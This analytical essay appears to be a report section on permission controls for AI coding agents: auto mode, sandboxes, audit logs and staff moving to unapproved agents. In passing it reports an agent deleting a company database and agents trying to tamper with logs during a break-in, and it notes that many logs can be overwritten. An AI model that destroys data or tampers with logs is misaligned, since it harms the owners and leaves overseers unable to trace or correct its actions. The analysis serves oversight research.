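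The interruptions may have little to do with danger, though. Users interrupted most often, in 32% of cases, to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and in another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching, and nobody was watching at Nuro at 3 a.m.

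The figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Users that active may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Following the same users over time would show much more clearly whether experience changes their habits.

Anthropic could examine only individual actions by customers' own agents. It estimated that 80% of these actions came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model classified the actions and tended to overreport human involvement, so the 80% and 73% figures are probably too high.

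### When safer sessions lead to more sessions

Economists call it offsetting behaviour when people respond to protection by taking more risk. Drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes, for example, followed the car in front more closely. In most fields the added risk cancels only part of the benefit, but a user can give an agent more work far more easily than a driver can take on more driving.

The total harm from agents is the number of sessions multiplied by the average harm per session. The table applies the rates from Anthropic's flagged sessions to all sessions. Nobody knows whether those rates are accurate for all sessions, so the results are only an illustration.

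| Sessions | Rate of serious, unrequested harm | Sessions with such harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with manual approval | 6.3% | 63 |
| 1,000 in auto mode | 2.4% | 24 |
| 1,250 in auto mode | 2.4% | 30 |
| 2,000 in auto mode | 2.4% | 48 |
| 2,625 in auto mode | 2.4% | 63 |

A 2.6-fold rise in the number of sessions would cancel the gain. Longer sessions would not add to the total in this calculation, because the rate per session already includes the harm they cause. But that rate could rise if people began to trust auto mode with more dangerous work.

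It's hard to measure how much a control increases use. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Cursor reports that agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than those outside it. But fewer stops don't mean that people give the agent proportionally more work. An agent that waits for a click 20 times may finish the same job as one that never waits. The 25% difference in output is a closer but still rough measure. If auto mode caused the whole difference, and sessions rose by the same proportion, total harm would still fall by about half.

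Overall use has grown much faster than that. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Most of this growth may have nothing to do with permission features. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, before auto mode came out and while manual approval was still the default. Better models and word of mouth are at least as likely to explain the growth. In the Microsoft study, engineers had more than three times the odds of trying the agent if over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it.

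Some users do the opposite of what the theory of offsetting behaviour predicts. Kunsman switches out of auto mode when an error could be catastrophic, and told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these careful professionals, so they may not be typical.

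A control can still be worthwhile if total harm rises. When an extra session replaces work a person would have done, only the difference in risk counts, because engineers also delete databases by hand. When the session produces something nobody would otherwise have made, the customer gets a benefit to set against the added risk. But outsiders may bear part of the harm while the customer receives the benefit, and outsiders are safer only if total harm falls.

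Anthropic could measure much of this itself. If it had changed the default for a random half of eligible users, it could have compared the number of sessions and the rate of harm in the two halves. Instead, it changed the default at different times for different types of plan, and the customers on those plans also differ in size, budget and security staff.

### What logs can and can't do

Unlike the other controls, an audit log provides almost all its benefits after an action. OpenAI's security staff use logs from Codex to understand alerts from employees' computers. An ordinary security tool can report that a program changed a file or tried to open a connection, but not why. According to OpenAI, the agent's log adds the employee's request, the approval decisions and the results of each action. An AI system uses these to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs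 attention, and security staff then review its analysis.

Logs can also make it easier to recover from an agent's mistakes. If the wholesaler's invoice agent gives 40 customers the wrong payment dates, staff can use a complete log to find those 40 accounts and correct them, provided the company has a copy of the old data. Without a log, they might have to restore the previous night's backup and lose everyone's work since then.

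A company can also use logs to set better permissions. OpenAI checks how often the sandbox blocks Codex or makes it ask for approval, and where the settings need adjusting. A company might find that employees approve the same harmless connection 50 times a day and decide to allow it permanently, or that an agent has never deleted a record and doesn't need permission to. Magnussen says that Garner Health's records of agent activity make the company much more confident in letting employees use agents widely. Logs can therefore also increase the use of agents, even though they don't directly make any single action safer.

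Safety and permission features can't undo an irreversible act. *Shall We Approve?* tested a system that showed an agent what its command had changed after the command had run, and left the agent to reverse the changes. The agent reversed them in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Harm remained in 35.3% of the runs, four times as often as with a system that required a judgment before the changes became final. Reversing the changes didn't help when the command had already sent a password to somebody else.

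Irreversible actions are rare, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight if 0.8% of its actions were irreversible. A log can record these actions but not undo them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies add monitoring and alerts to their logs. An alert could stop an agent that is sending wrong invoices one at a time, but it would have come too late for PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

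Many logs are also too weak for these uses. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and recommends storage that only accepts new entries. Agents have already tried to tamper with logs, during the events around the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

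### Whether strict controls push people to other agents

A control can make a company's approved agent safer and still increase total harm if employees switch to an agent the company doesn't manage. Goyal (2026) argues in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that bans have this effect.

The size of the effect depends on how much work moves to unapproved agents and how dangerous those agents are. Suppose a strict control halves the harm from each task done with the approved agent. If an unapproved agent causes three times as much harm per task as the approved agent did before the control, the company loses the whole benefit once 20% of the work moves. If the unapproved agent causes only 10% more harm, more than 80% of the work would have to move.

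Unapproved use of AI is common. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools that their employers have banned. Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, gives a similar figure for unapproved tools in general. These surveys show that many people ignore the rules, but not that the rules caused them to use the tools. Some of them would have used the same tools without a rule. The surveys also cover AI tools in general, so they may be weak evidence about agents.

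Other causes are just as plausible. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) links the use of outside tools to a lack of training and oversight, which suggests that some employees have too little guidance rather than too many restrictions. Seniority may also matter. In a survey reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to prefer speed to AI security controls. Security staff also have a harder time stopping an executive who avoids the company's agent.

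Blocking can work, as it did for one organization in the study of critical infrastructure. But some teams in the AWS interviews stopped asking for permission because of a long wait. A slow review may therefore discourage employees from seeking approval more than a strict limit does, because they face the delay before they have any approved agent to use.

There is better evidence that people move to weaker settings within the same product. Constant interruptions drove Gusto's engineers toward bypass mode and drove the Codex users Trębacz and colleagues describe toward full access. A narrow credential or a well-configured sandbox can be just as strict with few interruptions, so it gives people less reason to switch to a weaker setting.

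To test the effect properly, a company would have to measure the use of unapproved agents before and after it tightened a control, and compare the change with that in a similar department that kept the old rules. Accident records alone could be misleading, because if employees move to agents on their own accounts, the company's logs will record fewer accidents even if the real number has gone up.
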